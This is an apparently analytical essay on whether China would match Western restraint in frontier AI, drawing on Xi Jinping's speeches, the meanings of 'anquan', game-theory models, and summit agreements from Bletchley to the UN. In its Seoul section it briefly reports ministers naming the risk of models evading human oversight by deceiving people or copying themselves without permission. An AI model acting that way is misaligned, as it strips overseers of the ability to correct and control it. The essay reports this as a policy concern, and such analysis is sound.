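# Would China reciprocate Western restraint in frontier AI? The evidence

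## What reciprocity means and what would count as evidence for it

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, so any proposal that Western developers slow down raises the question of whether China would slow down too. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the effort to build the next ones. Restraint means deliberately doing less of that work than one could, through a pause, a cap, a delayed release or a binding safety condition. Reciprocity means that one side restrains itself because the other side did. A country that slows down for domestic reasons, or because it has run out of chips, is not reciprocating.

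In Washington the usual answer is that China would not slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Leavy (2026) makes the argument in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg used it before the Senate in 2018 to warn against limits on facial recognition. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.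 The argument is plainly useful to companies that dislike regulation, so it should be examined closely, but it may still be true.

People who reject the claim that China would exploit an American pause tend to argue that China would slow down too, that it could do little with the pause even if it wanted to, or both. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, called the idea that China would not slow down "complete BS", arguing that Beijing already regulates AI more heavily than Washington or Brussels does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories gain so much from following American ones that the United States could slow down and keep its lead, and could perhaps regulate without any agreement.

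The most prominent call for restraint in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on risk can keep up. The slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, according to the summary of the essay in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Most campaigners for a complete pause don't want America to stop alone either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites Pause AI, a campaign group at the far end of the movement that primarily asks for a treaty China would sign too.

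*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing and sets out four assumptions that the case for it requires. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, must be feasible soon. Sole control of it must bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for world domination. Who gets that lead must matter a great deal to everyone else. Finally, the rival must already be racing or be likely to start. Evidence of reciprocity would undercut this last assumption but would not affect the claims about the technology.

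A "racer" tries to reach the most advanced AI before its rivals. A "fast follower" stays close behind the leader and adopts what the leader has shown to work. An American pause would give a racer a chance to get ahead, but it would leave a fast follower without a leader to follow.

### Who would have to do the restraining

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with different jobs. The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the overall direction. The State Council issues national plans, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, treats AI mainly as a source of growth; Transformer cites an article in which the commission likened AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks to other governments. The Ministry of State Security looks for threats, and its minister wrote in September 2026 that AI had become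 the main field of technological competition, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which drew on the Washington Post. The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in July 2026 the ministry asked three companies whether and how they could stop foreigners from downloading their models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks public-facing models before they launch.

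China's leading AI laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and teams inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that ten or twelve Chinese models are near the frontier and that their makers compete fiercely. By his account, the government hardly knew of DeepSeek until its models of the winter of 2024–25 made it famous. The government then scolded DeepSeek for giving away something so good, but came to approve after the models won praise around the world. If this is even roughly right, a promise of restraint from Xi and a halted training run at a Chinese laboratory can each happen without the other.

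Many of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. The companies have less compute than their American rivals. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. American and allied export controls add to the shortage by limiting sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools and related services to China. Developers can partly compensate for this shortage through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

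### What the West might do, and what China might do in return

Western restraint could take at least four forms. One company might pause alone, as happened in the American pauses of 2026. The leading companies might pause together. Amodei's plan includes a stage where laboratories in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, though he concedes some of this would need government support. A government might impose a limit by law, or governments might negotiate a mutual limit that also binds China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion column on Amodei's essay, describes four levels of ambition in his version of a negotiated limit, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

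How much Chinese inaction would tell us depends on the kind of Western restraint. When one American company pauses, its American competitors carry on, and seen from Beijing the American frontier has barely slowed. Chinese inaction would then be very weak evidence against reciprocity, because there was hardly any national restraint to reciprocate. It would be strong evidence if China ignored a law that visibly cut American training for a year. With a negotiated limit, the evidence would be whether China signs and then whether it complies.

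It also matters whether a laboratory slows its development of AI or only delays releases. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on inputs and methods, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research, from rules that let laboratories keep building but require longer testing before release. A release delay does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory. Chinese planners who read that an American company has postponed a model cannot easily tell whether it has also slowed development, so there is little reason to expect them to recommend that China slow down in return.

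China, for its part, could respond in four ways:

- match the restraint, by limiting its own frontier work because the West had done so;
- slow down for lack of a leader to follow;
- carry on unchanged;
- speed up, to take the lead while the West stands still.

China would be reciprocating only if it matched Western restraint. But if Chinese progress slowed because there was no leader to follow, that might serve a pausing West nearly as well, and it would require neither trust nor a decision in Beijing. ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by staying close behind the leader: distillation, proven techniques, training data that gets cheaper after a few months, and stolen secrets. Suppose drafting is worth six months of progress to China. If American laboratories then kept each new model to themselves for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would lose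 about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Unlike real reciprocity, this protection is limited, because Chinese laboratories would still have their own engineers and chips and could overtake the West during a long enough halt.

The baseline for judging China's response is the path it was already on. That path slopes upwards, so carrying on unchanged is easy to confuse with speeding up. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, wrote in July that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow, even though it had signed safety declarations and joined talks with Washington. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese companies are, if anything, trying to move faster to narrow the gap. If they kept up the same effort through an American pause, that would count as carrying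 on unchanged.

### The argument in six premises

Hardly anyone who expects China to reciprocate sets the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it needs something like the following:

1. Beijing sees the danger. Chinese leaders believe that frontier AI could badly hurt China itself, for instance through loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.
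2. Its commitments mean something. What Chinese officials say and sign bears on what China then does.
3. It can restrain its own laboratories.
4. It is not set on being first.
5. It gains little by defecting, that is, by pressing on while the West holds back.
6. It could check the other side. This is the problem of verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that the other keeps it.

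The six premises make one another more likely, so treating them as independent understates the chance that all six hold. At 80% each, they would have only about a 26% chance of all holding if they were independent. But a leadership that was truly afraid of losing control of AI would have reason to supervise laboratories more tightly and would see less to gain from defecting. Some premises can also stand in for others, since the less Beijing could gain by cheating, the less checking either side needs.

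The sense of danger is harder to replace. Chan asks why China would agree to a slowdown if it does not think a crisis is imminent, and he says Chinese companies and policymakers believe rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off. Washington could pay or pressure Beijing into restraint it would not choose for safety reasons. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes this kind of pressure, arguing that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. His point also bears on the premise about being first, because a country may be content to follow for now but still refuse a deal that makes it follow permanently.

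Restraint in AI is hard to verify. The New Indian Express recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and remarks that an outside observer cannot tell a data centre where AI is building the next model from one where it is giving cooking advice. When restraint can't be verified, it is easy to suspect that it isn't real. A Chinese telecoms analyst told Global Times that no American company would really slow down, and that each only wanted others to. A reader in Beijing who believes that would see no restraint to reciprocate.

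### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models, and much of the disagreement is about which one fits. In each, two sides choose at the same time whether to show restraint or race. The numbers in the models represent how much a side values each outcome, and only comparisons between them matter.

| | Both restrain | One races alone | One restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 to the racer | 1 to the restrainer | 2 each |
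| Assurance game | 4 each | 3 to the racer | 1 to the restrainer | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other side restrains itself, racing scores 4 and restraint scores 3. If the other side races, racing scores 2 and restraint scores 1. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 that comes with mutual restraint. Trust does not help in a single round, because a government that felt sure of the other's restraint would still do better by racing.

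The assurance game, which many writers call the stag hunt, differs in one respect: each side prefers mutual restraint to a lone lead. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half. Two governments that both like mutual restraint best could still race if each put the probability of the other's restraint at 40%.

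Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in steps. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone restrainer gets 0. They first cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, since getting AGI first may not bring domination over a rival who is only slightly behind. Mutual restraint and lone racing now both have a payoff of 3, so they say racing no longer dominates. That is strictly true, but a cautious government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their last step changes the game by raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation lowers the risks from AI and perhaps the risk of war. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to restrain itself. They rightly warn against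 putting weight on the exact numbers. But a reader who doubts that cooperation brings such gains will still see a somewhat milder dilemma rather than an assurance game.

Both tables also treat the players as equals, which the United States and China are not. A columnist in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that allows for a gap between leader and laggard. Its possible outcomes include one in which both prefer a pause but fear being cheated, and one in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. According to the columnist, the laggard would stop sprinting if it came to see catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply would not have the same effect. If so, the premise about danger matters more than the premise about means.

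Beijing's present conduct doesn't show whether it sees an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a government in either game will race if it expects the other side to race. The games differ only in whether a player prefers mutual restraint or a lone lead, so useful evidence would show which Beijing prefers. If it preferred mutual restraint, as in an assurance game, it would ask for proof of American restraint, offer conditional promises of its own, and accept inspectors in Chinese data centres in exchange for having them in American ones. If it preferred a lone lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, it would favour limits that constrain the United States more, resist even mutual inspection, and build quietly during a Western pause. The best test would be how it responded to Western restraint that it could see and believed in.

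A third possibility, often missing from the race debate, is that Chinese leaders think they are in neither game because they do not expect a decisive prize soon. They would then see an American pause as neither an opportunity nor an example to follow. Evidence that China is not racing to AGI therefore does not show that it would reciprocate, although it is good news for a pausing West on other grounds.

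A country's conduct also affects what its rival expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that races may persuade its rival that racing is necessary, or that mutual restraint is hopeless, and so turn that rival into the opponent it feared. Transformer reported a small example from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that Washington's new AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

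### How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate

Cheap talk is a statement that a state would make whatever it intended. A costly signal is an act whose drawbacks only a state with the stated intention would be likely to accept. A worked example with invented figures shows how much the two can differ as evidence.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is a reciprocator, meaning a government that would match restraint it could verify. A senior Chinese leader then calls for international cooperation on AI risk. Suppose a reciprocator would make such a statement with 90% probability and a non-reciprocator with 70%, since the statement commits the government to nothing and is well received abroad. Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be reciprocators, and 270 of them would make the statement, as would 490 of the 700 non-reciprocators. Reciprocators would then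 be 270 of the 760 governments that made the statement, or a little over 35%, so hearing it should raise the observer's estimate by about five points.

Suppose instead that China takes a step that sets back its own AI work, such as halting a large training run and letting foreign inspectors confirm it. Perhaps only 30% of reciprocators would go so far, compared with 5% of non-reciprocators. Then 90 of the 300 reciprocators and 35 of the 700 non-reciprocators would act, and the estimate rises to 90 out of 125, or 72%. In the assurance game above, an observer who treats these estimates as the chance of Chinese restraint would still race after the speech but would hold back after the halted run.

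The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 6 to 1 for the act and about 1.3 to 1 for the speech. If the act never comes, the estimate drops only from 30% to 24%, because most reciprocators in the example would not have performed it either. Ten officials repeating one agreed line provide little more evidence than one official would.

Translation makes statements even weaker evidence. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a pledge on "AI *anquan*" may concern accident prevention, national security or control of information. An English reader can easily mistake a pledge about censorship for one about AI escaping human control. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers currently worry mostly about problems such as deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and social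 unrest.

A sacrifice by China is weak evidence of reciprocity if China would have made it anyway. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that China turned down the chance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which he estimates are about twice as good as Huawei's. Doing so sacrificed compute, which counts against the view that the government is pursuing AGI as fast as it can. But he attributes the refusal to a wish to build up Chinese chipmakers, and a government planning to compete over the long term on its own hardware would also have refused. The refusal is therefore almost no evidence of reciprocity. Neither are the Cyberspace Administration's pre-release checks, which by his count have covered 700 or 800 models. They began three or four years ago, before the West had shown any restraint that China could have been reciprocating. The checks bear on whether Beijing can control its laboratories,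 which is a different premise.

Hostile statements by Chinese officials are no better evidence than friendly ones. When Amodei published his essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused American AI executives of spreading threat narratives and stirring up confrontation, The Insider reported. A government with no intention of slowing down would say that, but so would one that meant to match American restraint and wanted better terms first.

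## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk

The case for reciprocity depends on China's leaders believing that AI is dangerous. Outsiders cannot observe what Xi Jinping and his colleagues believe, so most of the evidence is what they say and publish. Their language about controlling AI has become more specific since 2024, and Xi now speaks publicly about preventing it from getting out of control. He also continues to call for faster AI development, often in the same speech.

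### From a clause on oversight to "loss of control"

China was already using the phrase "human control" before the current debate. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, addressed to foreign governments, in which China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee included AI safety in one of the party's main domestic policy documents, the resolution of its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets the direction of economic reform. The long resolution calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, but the clause is very short and names no particular danger. It comes at the end of a passage on public security, after workplace safety, food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

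In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Most of the summary is about self-reliance in chips and software and the use of AI across the economy.

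Outsiders normally see only summaries of Politburo study sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. The summaries can leave out which risks leaders named. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries". In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials only to guard against "related risks". On 1 June the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the speech under his name as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). In that text he lists the risks as technology going out of control (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics and the misuse of data.

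Either the party's editors cut those words in January or somebody added them before June. Either way, the leadership chose to print them for domestic readers. But part of the apparent change over time may be a change in what the party publishes, since Xi could have spoken of loss of control in April 2025 without any outsider knowing.

Xi's next major statement, also for a domestic audience, was a speech to a national science conference on 8 July 2026. About 4,300 people attended, including heads of party, government and military departments, according to Hubei Daily (2026), which printed the speech in full. Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were showing an "increasingly apparent" double-edged effect, as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted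 this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

One phrase is weak support for that conclusion. Xi implied that the harm was already visible, but he didn't say what it was, and the remedies he listed were ethical guidelines, risk monitoring, emergency response and better protection of key sites. The warning came in the last of six points, after five about organising research, turning it into products, training young scientists, spending money well and evaluating results. Xi also put AI first in his list of frontier fields for major national projects, and he told the audience to speed up technological self-reliance so that China becomes a science and technology power by 2035.

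Nine days later, on 17 July, Xi gave the opening keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. Heads of state and government and heads of international organisations also attended, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains the clearest language on AI risk in this series. Xi asked how people are to get along with thinking machines. He called for attention to "inherent and secondary risks", for protection against abuse and malicious use, and for AI to stay "always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must constantly refine their measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

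The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) may matter nearly as much. Arcesati thinks it could reflect concern about safety flaws in the models' design. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, similarly reads the pair as risks internal and external to AI systems in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Her reading overlaps with the Western distinction between misaligned models and people who misuse them. Xi gave no examples, so both readings go somewhat beyond his words.

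Most of the keynote is about subjects other than risk. Xi's first point was about encouraging open source and spreading AI through every industry. He also called for respect for different civilisations and help for developing countries, for which he announced 5,000 training places over five years. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he called on governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xi named no country, but China's standing complaint is about American chip controls, and a foreign listener would easily have made the connection.

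On 24 September Xi stood beside Donald Trump at the White House and said that "we" had the capability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as "some openness to setting boundaries", in contrast to Trump, who had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In the words the paper quotes, Xi named a goal that almost any government would endorse, but he did not propose a boundary or say who should do what to achieve that goal.

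Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This came after trade, narcotics, illegal immigration and telecoms fraud in the account, and before Taiwan. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

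Xi's public wording became more specific up to July 2026 and then returned to a general formula. The reports of the two autumn meetings contain nothing about loss of control or inherent risks. This is weak evidence that his concern had faded, since leaders speak briefly at summits and the accounts are condensed. But the July language had not developed into a proposal by November.

### Two readings of *anquan*

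Early in the Shanghai keynote, Xi asked about algorithms that take part in decisions: 安全如何保障? The official English translation has "to ensure security". Another translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), translated by the AI model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Both are correct, but "security" suggests a system that hackers or hostile states might exploit, while "safety" suggests an automated system that makes a disastrous mistake.

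The official translators did not settle on one English word themselves. In the bilingual text of the speech, *anquan* comes out as "security", "secure", "safe" and "safety and security" in different places:

| Chinese phrase | Official English | Another rendering |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障? | how to ensure security | how to ensure safety |
| 确保安全可控 | ensure that AI is secure and controllable | ensure that AI is safe and controllable |
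| 发展和安全并重 | great emphasis on safety and security | equal weight for development and security |
| 国家安全 | national security | none |

The Chinese and English versions in the third row differ in substance as well as wording. In Chinese, Xi said that China had always given development and *anquan* equal weight, a standard party formula about balance. In the official English, he said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Foreign readers therefore miss what Chinese officials hear in the original, that safety must not crowd out growth.

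The most striking phrases in the keynote are "under human control" (处于人类控制之下) and "loss of control" (失控). Neither relies on the word *anquan*, and both mean much the same in Chinese and English, so they are better evidence of concern about runaway AI than pledges of safe and secure development.

"Control" is also ambiguous. Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the keynote, the party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, extends human control to preserving human judgement and power in general. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But she doubts that China's leaders are clearly worried about what foreign safety researchers call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

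Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the same conference but came away with different impressions of how Chinese officials use *anquan*. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that the working definition was security and control of information. He concluded that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to gain much support in Beijing, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and repeated a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". He agreed that *anquan* had mostly meant public safety and social stability in China, but thought the meaning was starting to widen.

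Graylin and Triolo disagree less than they seem to, because Graylin was reporting what regulators enforce and what laboratories care about, while Triolo was describing the speech and the specialists around it. Xi may well have started talking about loss of control before the people who check chatbots for politically sensitive answers had any reason to change what they check. If so, those checks should change over the next year or two. If they don't, Graylin's informants will have been the better guide to what the leadership wants.

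### How much the words are worth

Many of the statements were addressed to the people who have to carry them out, which is the best reason to take them seriously. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to warn its own science officials about AI or to print a line about runaway technology in a party journal. The party also circulates these texts widely. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) reports that the 8 July speech came out as a booklet within a week. On the day *Qiushi* published Xi's article on future industries, the People's Daily ran a long piece about it by Li Lecheng, the minister of industry, titled *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026).

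Officials act on such texts, but they have to decide which parts to act on. Li begins by quoting Xi's call for continual breakthroughs in future industries. One would expect an industry minister to choose that passage, and it fairly reflects the article, which is mostly about how to support new industries. Cai Qi, one of the party's most senior leaders, addressed the national science association during the same July gathering. In the passage that Tracking People's Daily translates, he praised AI breakthroughs against a background of "intense and complex" competition between major countries and did not mention risk.

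Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that Xi's keynote would most likely lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish. Such changes would support the view that Xi's words affect what China does, but they would be domestic regulation rather than a response to Western restraint.

These statements are weak signals to the United States, because Chinese leaders risked very little by making them. Xi's call at the White House was especially safe, since his host had already rejected limits and was not going to ask him to accept one. The repetition adds little, because Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in almost the same words in April 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, which suggests a settled position rather than three separate expressions of alarm.

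Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, observes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to pay it more attention as those models approached the frontier. This timing fits poorly with the sceptics' further argument that talk of shared danger suits a country that is behind, since it may persuade the leading country to slow down. If that were China's aim, its officials should have talked about the danger most when they were furthest behind.

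Xi's requests don't fit the theory well either. In the texts discussed here, he asks for openness, a larger role for the United Nations and an end to restrictions in the name of national security, but he never asks the United States to slow down. Most of what he asks for would help China move faster.

Lu offers a more plausible self-interested motive. A country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' worries, particularly in markets where it hopes to sell. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks Beijing's pitch is aimed at the many countries without frontier laboratories rather than at Washington. Lu does not claim to know whether the new attention to safety is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi could easily have both a real fear of AI and a wish for standing, and either would lead to much the same speeches.

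On balance, the record gives modest support to the premise that Beijing sees the danger. China's leaders have very probably considered the possibility of AI escaping control, and some of the evidence comes from texts for their own officials. How likely or how close they think it is remains unclear. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers regard rapid self-improvement as a distant prospect. That is compatible with everything Xi has said, since a government can plan for an emergency it does not expect for twenty years.

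The statements give much weaker support to the idea that China would hold back in return for Western restraint. None of the speeches, articles and official accounts discussed here contains an endorsement of a pause or a limit on AI capabilities. The closest a senior leader came was at Davos in January 2025, when Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that one can't press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are not under control. His remark puts a condition on speed, but he was arguing for better safeguards so that AI could develop quickly.

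Xi made the same argument in Shanghai when he said that AI should be a fine horse that gallops with both speed and stability. In the Chinese version of his sentence on loss of control, he likewise says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve the measures that keep it in check. He treats the speed as given and asks regulators to keep up. None of these texts contains a conditional offer that would suggest he sees an assurance game.

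## What China has signed and agreed with other governments

An agreement could still contain a Chinese offer to hold back if others do, since governments sometimes sign terms that they would not volunteer in a speech. China has joined several international statements on AI since 2023, and in September 2026 it agreed to a regular dialogue on AI with the United States. None of these texts, nor any that the United States has joined, limits how far or how fast a country may develop frontier AI. So far, neither government has made a promise of restraint specific enough to test whether it is kept.

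### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration there (UK government, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accepted that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, and counted problems of control among the dangers. China had therefore accepted much the same idea almost three years before Xi's first known warning about loss of control.

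China's signature on *The Bletchley Declaration* is useful evidence that Beijing sees the danger, but the signatories promised very little, and a government could do nothing more and still keep its word. In the main paragraph on developers, the signatories affirm that the makers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety and "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

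South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. It produced three documents that are easy to confuse:

- the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted on 21 May;
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the next day;
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed.

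China did not sign either of the government documents from the AI Seoul Summit. It does not appear in the full lists of signatories published with both texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Chinese government representatives did join the second day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

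China's absence from the leaders' declaration provides almost no evidence about its attitude to AI risk. The ten countries that signed were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and they pledged to "protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing was never likely to sign up to.

It is harder to explain why China did not sign the ministerial statement, because the signatories were not only American allies. They included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The statement was also more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped, before the next summit in France, to propose capability thresholds at which the risk would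 be severe without safeguards.

Beijing may have disliked the thresholds, the references to human rights law, or the plan to work through a Western-led network of AI safety institutes. Whatever the reason, it was willing to discuss severe risks but not to sign the document that came closest to defining them. That counts slightly against the premise that China's commitments will grow more concrete over time. Signing would have committed China to little, though. The ministers wrote of an "ambition" to develop proposals, and nothing in their statement requires a developer to stop at a threshold, even once one is defined.

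### What Zhipu promised

The companies went further than the governments. They pledged "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not manage severe risks, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). No other text discussed here includes a limit on development. The companies also promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do. Each was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments by the French summit in February 2025, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

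The commitments restrain companies only weakly, because they are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A company that wanted to carry on could set the threshold high or declare its safeguards good enough.

It is not clear that Zhipu has ever published a framework. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes those of two other signatories outside the United States, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so companies other than the American giants were able to produce one. If Zhipu has not published one, it has failed to keep the easiest part of its promise.

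Even a clear failure by Zhipu to keep its pledge would be weak evidence about the Chinese state, which had not signed and had no duty to make Zhipu comply. It would be better evidence about how companies are penalised for ignoring such a pledge, and there appears to be no penalty. The Carnegie Endowment hoped that more Chinese companies would sign at the French summit, because Chinese industry had adopted similar promises at home. The British government added more organisations to its list in February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

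American companies have done better on paper. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI had published frameworks and put most of them into practice, while OpenAI was still putting its framework into practice. It could not tell how much of their published frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta were using. The favourable ratings relied on the companies' own survey answers. A published framework is useful because outsiders can hold the company to it, but it does not prove that the company would stop.

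### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

China signed the next summit statement, in Paris in February 2025, but this time the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The French hosts had shifted the emphasis from danger to opportunity, and the statement was about making AI open, inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy. It contained none of the thresholds that the ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

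Neither China's signature on the Paris statement nor the American refusal to sign is good evidence that China had become the more cautious of the two powers. The statement required nothing of Chinese laboratories, and signing it suited a government that wants to look like a friend of countries without frontier AI. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, but a government can reject a vague declaration and still care about specific risks.

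The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than eighty others. By then the summits had moved far away from Bletchley's focus on AI risks. The New Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary, which made it easy for both governments to agree.

At the United Nations, China and the United States at first supported each other's resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus, so China did not object. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, with US support. Neither resolution is legally binding, and both cover only civilian uses of AI.

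In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The following February it approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence but cannot order anyone to stop training a model. The vote reflected a disagreement about where governments should discuss AI. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Three days earlier Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, had welcomed talks with China but written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*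 (2026).

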